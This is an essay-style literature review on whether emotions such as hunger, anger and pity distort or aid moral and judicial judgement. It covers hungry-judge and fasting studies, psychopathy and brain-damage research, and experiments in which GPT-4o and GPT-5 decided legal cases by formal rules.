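In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer, by roughly 10 per cent for each additional hour. They used roughly half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges. Observant Muslims take no food or water from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, so the length of the fast varies with the season and latitude, which are unrelated to the cases. Higher courts also overturned the Muslim judges' rulings less often when the fast was longer. These results are evidence against the idea that hunger by itself makes judges harsh or clouds their judgement.

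Fasting differs from missing lunch because a judge fasts on purpose, in a month that his religion associates with mercy, and the religious meaning may have made him lenient in spite of the hunger. Still, the fasting study has a far larger sample than the parole study and points in the opposite direction, so it is unclear which way to correct for a human judge's hunger.

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) is the best-known field study of anger and disappointment. It examined juvenile court decisions in one US state between 1996 and 2012. In the week after a prominent college football team lost a game it had been expected to win, judges gave sentences about a month longer on average. The extra time fell mainly on black defendants, and unexpected wins made no difference. The objection about the order of cases doesn't apply here, because courts don't schedule juvenile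 hearings according to unexpected football results. But such losses are rare, so the estimate is based on a limited number of weeks.

Heyes and Saberian (2019) compared 207,000 decisions by US immigration judges with the outdoor temperature. They found that judges ruled in the applicant's favour 6.55 per cent less often when the day was ten degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The legal scholar Holger Spamann enlarged the sample and could not reproduce the result.

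Spamann also re-examined a study by Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), which had reported longer prison sentences just after the clocks go forward in spring, when people have lost an hour's sleep. The study measured only defendants who went to prison, but judges can also be severe or lenient in deciding whether to imprison someone at all. When Spamann included defendants who received no prison sentence, the effect disappeared. Chatziathanasiou, who describes these exchanges, regards research on judges' moods as much less solid than research on their political views, partly because much of it starts from a striking intuition and has little theory behind it. Meier and colleagues still cite both the temperature study and the sleep study in support of their own findings.

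### Anger, disgust and stress in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly choose which participants are made to feel an emotion, so the results aren't skewed by who comes before which judge on which day. But the judgements have no consequences, and the people making them are usually volunteers.

In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed some people a film clip of a bully beating up a boy and showed others a neutral clip. Everyone then judged a set of unrelated cases in which someone's negligence had injured another person. Those who had seen the bully blamed the negligent people more and wanted harsher punishment for them. Their anger carried over to people who hadn't caused it, like the housing officer's anger at the driver. But the effect was weaker among people who expected to explain their judgements to someone afterwards. Judges have to give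 reasons, which a higher court may read, so an experiment with anonymous volunteers could exaggerate how much anger affects their decisions.

Disgust appears to have little or no effect on how harshly people judge wrongdoing, although earlier experiments suggested otherwise. In those experiments, people who had smelled something foul or drunk something bitter condemned wrongdoing more severely than others did. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished, and found a *d* of 0.11. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even this estimate was probably too high, because journals prefer positive results, which makes studies that found no effect harder to locate. When Landy and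 Goodwin corrected for this bias, the estimated effect fell to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

A later replication of one of the most cited experiments, in which people drank a bitter liquid before judging, also found no reliable effect. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) tested 1,137 people in 11 samples, compared with 57 participants in the original.

There is less research on stress. Researchers usually have people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel, then present them with moral dilemmas. *Stress alters personal moral decision making* (Youssef et al., 2012) found that stressed people were less willing to harm one person directly in order to save several. *Does stress alter everyday moral decision-making?* (Starcke et al., 2011) used more ordinary conflicts between people's own interests and those of others, and found no overall difference between stressed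 and calm participants. Both experiments had only a few dozen participants.

The first result is also hard to interpret, because moral theories disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Stress may have worsened those participants' judgement, or made them less willing to do something they should not do.

### How much of this supports replacing the judge?

The parole effect matters most to the debate about machines, and the best current estimate of it is between 10 and 30 points over a session, rather than 65. Nobody has shown that hunger causes it. The findings on anger and football are plausible and still stand, but other researchers need to replicate them. The temperature and disgust findings have not held up. The dramatic figures are therefore unreliable, but people's states may still affect their judgements, because a study can easily miss a small effect, or effects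 that push different judges in different directions.

Chatziathanasiou wrote his article because the dramatic figures had become a stock argument for using AI in court. By October 2021, other works had cited the original study more than 1,400 times. One of his examples is the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answers worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that judges are biased too, citing both hunger before lunch and football. If judges really did refuse nearly everybody just before lunch, almost any software would be an improvement, and there would be little reason to examine its own faults.

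Chatziathanasiou wants people to examine those faults. Some American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such a program can disadvantage a racial group even without data on race, because other facts, such as income or neighbourhood, are related to race. The companies that sell the software may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust its scores too much, even after a warning. He thinks that if Israel had handed its bail decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, it would have taken on these new risks without solving any existing problem.

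He also worries about public trust. The German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland has already used the hungry judges study in a post calling for putting judges on a diet so that they would be harsher on criminals.

His verdict that there is no hungry-judge effect now looks too strong, given the new data from the same parole system. If Meier and colleagues are right, the problem existed, and 12 points matters a lot to a prisoner who is tenth in the queue. But his advice about AI doesn't depend on the effect being zero. A state like fatigue can be a good reason to change how people work without being a good reason to replace them. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks for judges, which would cost very little and bring none of the risks of software. A court could also make sure that prisoners without lawyers don't always come last. The experiment on anger suggests that having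 to explain a decision helps too.

Software might have a more modest use in flagging decisions that irrelevant factors may have swayed. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes that such factors, which would include the timing of lunch, have the most influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts. A program could, for example, look for refusals late in a session where similar prisoners had succeeded earlier in the day, and send them back for a second look. The judge would still make the decision, so the program would only need to be good at spotting inconsistency.

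Suppose a developer instead trained a program on the past rulings of the Israeli boards and let it make the decisions. If the program had no information about the time of day, it could not treat the tenth prisoner worse for being tenth. But it would learn from the rulings that prisoners without a lawyer usually fail, and it would keep refusing them whatever the time of day.

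## Does good moral judgement depend on emotion?

Tiredness does not help a parole judge decide well, but many philosophers and psychologists think that people who felt no pity, guilt or anger at cruelty would judge badly, or would not be making moral judgements at all.

This view treats three claims as one. People may need emotion to learn moral concepts, since a child who never minded another child's crying might not understand why hitting is wrong. They may need it to notice what matters in a case, as when pity makes the housing officer look up and see that the woman is shaking. And they may need it to motivate them to act. An officer who doesn't care could know that the woman has the strongest claim to the room and still give it to someone else.

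For machines, the most important claim is that noticing what matters in a case requires emotion. A machine doesn't learn morality as a child does, and its designers can make it act on its verdicts. But if that claim is true, a machine without emotion will miss things that matter in a file and get cases wrong.

### Intuitions and trolleys

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that most moral judgements come from intuition. The judgement comes suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and people are not aware of any steps that led to it. They look for reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade others. Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and keep it secret. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention birth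 defects, the interviewer reminds them of the contraception, and they try another reason. Many end up saying they can't explain it but still know it was wrong.

In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that many people don't believe that Julie and Mark came to no harm. Someone who expects the affair to damage the siblings' relationship has a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer refuses to accept that reason. Quick judgements also don't have to be emotional. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical while feeling very little about it, often without being able to name the rule.

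The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger part in moral judgement. His theory tries to explain people's responses to two stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can turn a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would turn the switch but wouldn't push the man, although both actions would kill one person to save five. *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* summarises Greene's explanation, a dual-process model in which automatic emotional responses usually lead people to refuse to harm someone, while slower, controlled thinking leads them to the utilitarian answer, the one that saves the most lives.

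Brain scans show that areas involved in emotion are more active when people consider pushing the man. But scans don't show whether the emotion causes the judgement or follows from it, so researchers have studied people whose emotions have changed because of an injury.

### Patients who feel less guilt

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region at the front of the brain, above the eyes, that people need for normal emotions. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients who had suffered damage to both sides of this region as adults. Their general intelligence was largely intact, but according to their families and clinical interviews they showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. Emotional arousal normally makes people sweat slightly, so their skin conducts electricity better, but the patients'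 skin did not react normally to disturbing pictures. The researchers compared them with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 without moral content, or on the 11 in which the harm was impersonal, like turning the switch. The other 21 involved personal harm, like pushing the man. In eight of these, almost everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. For example, nobody in any group would abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. In the remaining 13, the harm would save other people, as when someone smothers a baby so that a group can survive. In these scenarios, a patient's odds of saying yes were 4.7 times a healthy person's. If 30 in 100 healthy people said yes to a scenario, that ratio would mean about 67 in 100 patients did.

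Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them. The patients followed a rule when it was the only one that applied, but when the two conflicted, they felt less horror at the harm and chose to save more people. On this reading, emotion affects how much weight a person gives to a fact she has noticed.

Six patients is very few, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies in which people with a form of dementia that blunts emotion also gave more utilitarian answers. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to such a dilemma are less willing to endorse the harm, and patients with ventromedial damage show no such reaction before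 they endorse it. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more aroused than other people and less willing to sacrifice anyone.

The ventromedial patients do have emotions, though. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. These patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both these rejections and the patients' answers to hypothetical dilemmas. It also points out that the game involved real money,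 whereas the deaths in the dilemmas were imaginary. So these patients are a poor model for a machine that feels nothing, because they seem to have less compassion than other people and less control over their anger.

### Did the patients judge worse?

Greene doesn't think the utilitarian answers were mistakes. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional responses, shaped by evolution, culture and personal experience. They work well for familiar problems, such as whether to lie to a friend, but we have no reason to expect them to work for new ones. They also respond to things that seem morally irrelevant, such as whether the person doing harm uses physical force. In one of his experiments, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63 per cent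 approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this argument rests on the premise that pushing is no worse than using a trapdoor, which people accept by intuition, and not on the brain scans. This is a good objection to the claim that neuroscience can show which answer is correct, but it leaves Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems mostly intact. That advice supports unemotional machines less than one might expect, because a housing office deals mostly with familiar problems, and Greene thinks emotions are fairly reliable for those.

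There is clearer evidence that the patients overlook something morally important. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that people with ventromedial damage tend to judge actions by their outcome and neglect the intention behind them. If a man puts what he thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, they are likely to judge him too leniently, which few people on any side of the trolley debate would defend. However, the review suggests that the patients have trouble considering anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's intentions, so their leniency could come from a lack of imagination as much as a lack of feeling.

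### Gut feelings

Antonio Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, had already proposed how emotion helps people notice what matters. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994), the brain stores the bodily feelings that went with past outcomes. When a person considers a similar option, the feeling partly returns, and a sinking stomach marks the option as bad before she has thought it through. She can then concentrate on the remaining options.

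Damasio's group tested this with a card game in which players draw from four decks for play money. Ten cards from either bad deck win $1,000 but lose $1,250, while ten from either good deck win $500 but lose only $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks and begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage don't sweat in advance and keep choosing the bad decks. The group reported that some healthy players avoided the bad decks before they could say which ones they were. In 2004, Maia and McClelland repeated the game with more careful questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. These players may therefore have been acting on what they knew, and the sweating may have been a by-product.

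Damasio also describes offering a patient a choice of two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man agreed at once. He could easily find relevant considerations, but he seemed to have no sense that most of them were too trivial to bother with.

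### Learning right from wrong

The patients in these studies had grown up with normal emotions, so they had learned their moral rules before the damage. Patients injured as adults usually still know those rules. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. When asked about moral dilemmas, they reasoned like young children, mostly about how to avoid punishment.

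This is the best evidence that people need emotion to learn moral concepts, but it comes from two people. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, adds that early damage of this kind makes people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions. Children who can't learn from consequences will have trouble learning any rule, moral or not.

Even if children need emotion to learn good moral judgement, a language model might not, because it learns from what people who had those emotions wrote about cruelty and kindness.

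### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths show little guilt or empathy and often harm others. If moral judgement requires emotion, they should be bad at it.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether moral judgement depends on emotion, using a task that Elliot Turiel had developed for children. The interviewer describes a child who hits another child, or who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be all right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten others. The psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of wrong, while the other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do. Several philosophers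 concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts.

But the psychopaths erred by being too strict. As Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they tended to say that everything would still be wrong, whoever permitted it. They may have been unable to tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, or they may have wanted to look reformed because they were in prison. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version, which makes it harder to look reformed by calling everything wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

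In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 dilemmas of the kind Koenigs and colleagues used to 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In a separate stress test, the psychopaths were the only group whose level of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise, which suggests that their emotional responses were flat. Yet the groups' answers to the dilemmas did not differ significantly. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the psychopaths did say yes more often than the other groups in 8 of the 11 dilemmas that asked about doing personal harm to one person to benefit others.

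Larger samples suggest that any difference is small. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) cites the team's earlier analysis of 23 studies, which found correlations of 0.10 between psychopathy and moral reasoning and 0.16 between psychopathy and answers to sacrificial dilemmas (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Psychopathy would then account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. In a new sample of 191 students, selfish and manipulative traits were associated with less principled reasoning, but coldheartedness, the trait closest to a lack of feeling, did not predict moral judgement.

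These tests may be too easy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer standard dilemmas by applying abstract principles, so their answers don't show whether they mind causing distress. Psychopathy did make a difference in its experiment, which separated judgements about emotional distress from judgements about physical harm. Passing a written test also doesn't show that someone would notice when a person in front of them is frightened.

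Psychopathy better supports the claim that people need emotion to motivate them to act. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with these traits differ from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they consider right. Koenigs and Cima both asked "Would you...?", so their studies may have measured willingness to act as much as moral judgement. Psychopaths are also impulsive, so lack of feeling may not explain everything they do.

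### Sentimentalists and rationalists

Sentimentalists are philosophers who think that moral judgement is based on emotion. Jesse Prinz defends a strong version of this view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that to believe something is wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions such as anger when others do it and guilt when one does it oneself. On his account, an officer who could never feel anything about an illegal eviction would not believe that it was wrong, even if she wrote in the file that it was.

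Shaun Nichols has a more modest theory, in which people learn rules from those around them, and rules against upsetting things come to seem different from mere conventions. He predicted that disgusting acts would seem wrong in the same way as harmful ones, even if they hurt nobody. In one scenario from his experiment, a man at a dinner party spits in his glass of water before drinking it. As predicted, people tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and those who were easily disgusted considered it more serious.

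Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the spitting had a bad effect on anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent said it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say the hosts' permission made no difference. When the researchers measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks beforehand, it no longer predicted whether they would consider the act wrong without a rule against it. People in the original experiment may also have been thinking about the effect on the other guests.

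Rationalists, who base moral judgement on reasoning, also appeal to autism. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that if moral concern came from empathy, autistic people, who often have difficulty telling what others feel, should resemble psychopaths. But many autistic people care a great deal about fairness and duty. She thinks this comes from a concern to act for good reasons. Sentimentalists can answer that a person who is slow to notice a friend's distress may still be upset by it once she knows, whereas a psychopath may notice it immediately and not mind. I think this answer succeeds. Autism shows that moral concern doesn't require skill at reading other people's feelings, but it may still require having feelings oneself.

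In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning about things like outcomes and intentions, much of it fast and unconscious. Emotions can draw attention to a fact, but they often follow the judgement. He relies partly on the finding that incidental disgust, which has an unrelated cause such as a bad smell in the room, has almost no effect on moral judgements. This is a problem for theorists who used the early disgust experiments as evidence, but it is little evidence about integral emotions, which are caused by the thing being judged, such as anger at a cruel eviction.

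### Anger at an injustice

Seneca's critics can say that a person who never felt anger would be slower to notice a wrong. Amia Srinivasan makes a different case for anger in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). She separates whether anger does any good from whether it is apt, meaning that it fits what happened. Suppose the woman shouts at her landlord and he responds by keeping her deposit. Her anger has made things worse, but it is still apt because he had wronged her. Srinivasan compares anger at injustice to the appreciation of beauty. A person can know from a guidebook that a painting is beautiful, but she appreciates its beauty only when she sees it. Those who tell victims to calm down for their own good are asking them to give up this kind of appreciation, and Srinivasan regards having to choose between apt anger and one's own good as a further injustice.

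Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that ordinary anger includes a wish for payback. If the woman thinks that making the landlord suffer will undo her nights in the car, she is mistaken. If she wants to bring him down because he humiliated her, payback might work, but she has made the issue her status instead of her home. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, in which a person thinks that something is outrageous and must not happen again, and immediately turns to what can be done. Srinivasan denies that anger always seeks revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may only want him to recognise what he did.

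The two views have similar consequences for the housing officer. On either view, she can see the changed locks as an outrage, but she shouldn't give the woman the room to spite the landlord if the officer's own friend needs it more. A calm colleague who checked that the landlord really had changed the locks could also decide to give the woman the room, though on Srinivasan's view he might not fully appreciate the injustice.

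### Psychopathic robots and moral zombies

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, applied the psychopath comparison to machines in *Moral Appearances* (2010). He argued that if morality requires emotion, a robot that merely follows moral rules will resemble a psychopath, who may know the rules but doesn't care about them. Building such robots could therefore be dangerous.

The comparison between psychopaths and unemotional machines is weaker than it looks. A psychopath harms people partly because he wants money, sex or excitement and lacks the guilt that would hold him back. A machine without emotions has no such appetites, though its owners may give it a goal that has a similar effect. Later evidence also suggests that psychopaths answer moral questions much as other people do. If they are any guide to unemotional machines, we should worry more about what the machines will do when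 a rule gets in the way of a goal than about how they answer moral questions.

Coeckelbergh doubted that robots could have real emotions, and proposed looking at appearances instead. People can't see into one another's minds, so they rely on faces, voices and behaviour when they treat someone as a moral being. A robot that displayed emotions convincingly enough might be treated similarly. People may well respond this way, but that wouldn't make the robot's decisions any better. A housing program that said it was sorry could win the woman's trust even if her hunger had no effect on its decision. A look of pity on a military robot would not provide the safeguard that Human Rights Watch sees in a soldier's compassion.

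Carissa Véliz goes further in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She argues that a being that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be responsible for what it does. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines one that behaves as a moral person would, and argues that algorithms are similar. They can't understand what it means to hurt someone, because that takes experience of pain, and their "values" are only items on a list, perhaps ranked by number.

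One objection is that people often judge well about suffering they have never experienced, as a man may when he decides how much pain relief to offer a woman in labour. Véliz can reply that he has at least felt some pain. But her argument is about whether the algorithm understands and can answer for what it does, so even if it succeeds, the list could still have the right items in the right order.

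### Can a machine do what emotion does?

The usual reply to Coeckelbergh and Véliz is that a machine could have the function of an emotion without the feeling. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had already described emotion as a mechanism that interrupts whatever a system is doing when something more urgent comes up. A housing program could stop working through its queue when a file mentioned a child sleeping in a car, and handle that file first. It could also have a rule for when to stop deliberating, so that it wouldn't spend half an hour on a decision as Damasio's patient did.

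The hard part is deciding what should trigger the interruption. A program with a fixed list will respond to "child" and "car", but not to a detail its designers didn't foresee, such as a tenant who apologises every time someone knocks at the door. The officer can feel pity at a detail that nobody has listed. A language model may also respond to such details, because it has learned from many descriptions of people in trouble.

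Researchers can test this by changing one fact at a time. For example, they can give a machine two files that are identical except that in one the woman has not eaten, and see whether its ranking changes as it should. The brain-damage studies suggest which files to use. Patients who felt little guilt gave the same answers as everyone else in the eight easy cases, so good answers in easy cases are weak evidence that a machine has good moral judgement. The useful tests would be cases where two considerations conflict, an intention matters more than the outcome, or the important detail is one that nobody told the machine to look for.

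A machine that passed might also have some of emotion's faults. If it moved a file up the queue whenever the applicant sounded distressed, it would overlook applicants who hide their distress, as people moved by pity do. Designers would have to decide which parts of emotion's function they wanted.

### Moral agents and correct decisions

Much of this dispute is about whether a machine can be a moral agent, someone who understands what they are doing and can deserve praise or blame for it. Prinz and Véliz give reasons to think that a machine without feelings cannot be one. Such a machine could still be what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent.

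Whether a decision is correct depends on the facts of the case and the weight they deserve. A program that understands nothing could give the room to the right person, even though the officer, who is a moral agent on anyone's account, could wrongly give it to the man with four hundred pounds. Moral agency becomes important when the program makes a mistake. If it sends the woman back to her car, it cannot feel guilty or deserve blame, so somebody in the housing department has to answer to her for the decision.

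## What happens when a machine judge ignores sympathy?

A program that feels no pity could fail to notice that the woman in the car is hungry, but it would also be harder to charm. Courts are a good place to study both effects, because the law requires judges to consider some facts about a person and ignore others. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. Judges usually claim that they do. When a senator asked Elena Kagan, now on the US Supreme Court, whether the heart decides the hardest part of a case, she replied that "it's law all the way down", according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

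### The general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* with 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers). Each judge had about 50 minutes to decide an appeal closely based on a real case at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces the documents. The defendant was a general whose army had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel, training and officers' pay. He knew that the group was committing grave crimes against civilians, and the trial court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting them. The appeal court had to decide whether someone who helps such a group is guilty only if he specifically directs his help towards its crimes. The prosecution accepted that the general had not done this, so he would go free if the law required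 specific direction.

The researchers varied the precedent, an earlier decision by the same court. Some judges read about a ruling that rejected the requirement, which supported the conviction. Others read about one that mentioned it with approval, which supported an acquittal. Neither ruling settled the matter. For instance, the defence could answer the first by saying that the man convicted in that case, unlike the general, had been at the scene of the crimes.

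They also varied the general, but kept what he had done to help the armed group the same. In one version he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who became chairman of the United Serbia Party after retiring. In the other he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who joined a commission for reconciliation with Bosnia and whose lawyers said he deeply regretted the bloodshed.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. But they upheld the two generals' convictions at rates that differed by 45 per cent (presumably percentage points), and were more lenient towards Horvat. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

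Only about 16 judges considered each general, so the 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect of precedent. Still, it avoids the main problem with the hungry-judge study, because the researchers decided which judge got which case.

It is less clear that sympathy moved the judges. Horvat was sorry, but he had worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, while Vuković had attended meetings with Slobodan Milošević. American judges may have sympathized with Horvat because he was sorry, or they may have preferred the general who was on better terms with their own side.

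### GPT-4o hears the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o under nearly the same conditions. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The researchers call GPT-4o a formalist judge, one who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

Law students behave in the same way. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant. They also consulted the documents in a different pattern than the judges did and gave different written reasons.

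Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude wrote and the researchers lightly edited. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't show whether the cause is the model's design, its training text or the way its developers refined it.

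Models may ignore sympathy because of the text they learn from. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. The federal judges in the experiment wrote in this way. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, which had apparently influenced them far more. A model that learned from such opinions would learn to decide cases the way judges say they do. Models' indifference to sympathy may not carry over to other settings, since emotional wording shifts their ratings in some experiments on everyday moral questions.

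### A car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated another experiment on judges. The original, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The case had links to more than one state, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied, a question known as choice of law. Some judges had to apply a rule and others a standard. A rule might require the court to always apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require it to apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case. The researchers also varied which decision the law supported and which party was more sympathetic.

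Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, followed the law in every decision. Posner said in his lecture that the AI models made no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes | None detected | Strong |
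| 91 law students | War crimes | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | None detected |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Followed every time | None |

The judges who decided the car accident case showed no sign of being influenced by sympathy, even though there were twice as many of them as in the other group, so we can't conclude that judges generally rule for the people they like. In both experiments, the law had less effect on judges than one would expect. In their review *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) call the law's effect "puzzlingly weak" in the few experiments that have measured it directly.

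A score of 100 per cent also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as a mistake, as Klerman and Spamann did, but it concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. A standard such as "the closest connection" leaves room for disagreement that a rule such as "the place of the accident" does not.

### Bias or discretion?

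Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans because it followed the law more accurately, or a worse one. Posner leans towards worse, and asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges are better than students, and a model decides as students do, it may lack something judges learn on the job, such as when a rule will produce an unjust result. Claude's summary suggested that AI could be valuable where human emotion might cloud judgement, but the researchers added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

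This argument has a gap. Judges are better than students at many things, such as running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, but they could be better overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's nationality. Showing that their leniency towards Horvat was wise requires finding something about Horvat that justified it.

It is hard to find a legal reason for treating the two defendants differently. The judges had to decide whether the sympathetic defendant was guilty of aiding and abetting, and neither his later regret nor his work for reconciliation changes what he did during the war. The law was unsettled, so a judge could reasonably have acquitted him, but it was equally unsettled for Vuković. A judge who thought the requirement was good law should have acquitted both men.

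The judges' written reasons also count against the idea that they were exercising discretion. A judge who knowingly departs from a rule because following it would be unjust can explain why, and a higher court can then consider whether she was right. None of these judges gave the defendant's character as a reason. They may have been unaware of its influence, or known that they weren't allowed to mention it. Either way, nobody reading the decision could have checked that influence.

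### Equity and mercy

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains when a judge should depart from a rule. He says that laws have to be general, so some cases will come up that the lawmaker did not foresee. The judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone. In the *Rhetoric*, he imagines a law that sets a heavy penalty for striking someone with an iron object. A man wearing an iron ring who hits somebody with his hand has broken the letter of that law, even though the lawmaker was not thinking of rings.

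Suppose the housing office requires applicants to bring a tenancy agreement. The woman can't, because hers is in the flat and the locks have been changed. If the officer feels sorry for her and accepts a neighbour's statement instead, sympathy has helped the officer notice a case that whoever wrote the rule overlooked, and she can explain what they missed. If the officer waives the requirement for a charming man who just left his agreement at home, she has no such explanation. She can check herself by asking whether she would make the same exception for someone she disliked.

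Martha Nussbaum extends this idea to punishment in her article "Equity and Mercy" (1993). She thinks a judge should follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, noticing the pressures that made it hard for him to act well. Such a judge still finds that he did wrong, but she may punish him less. Legal defences such as provocation and duress already allow for some pressures of this kind. Nussbaum draws on Seneca, who opposed anger in judges but recommended mercy. He distinguished mercy from pity, which he thought was a response to a person's suffering regardless of its cause.

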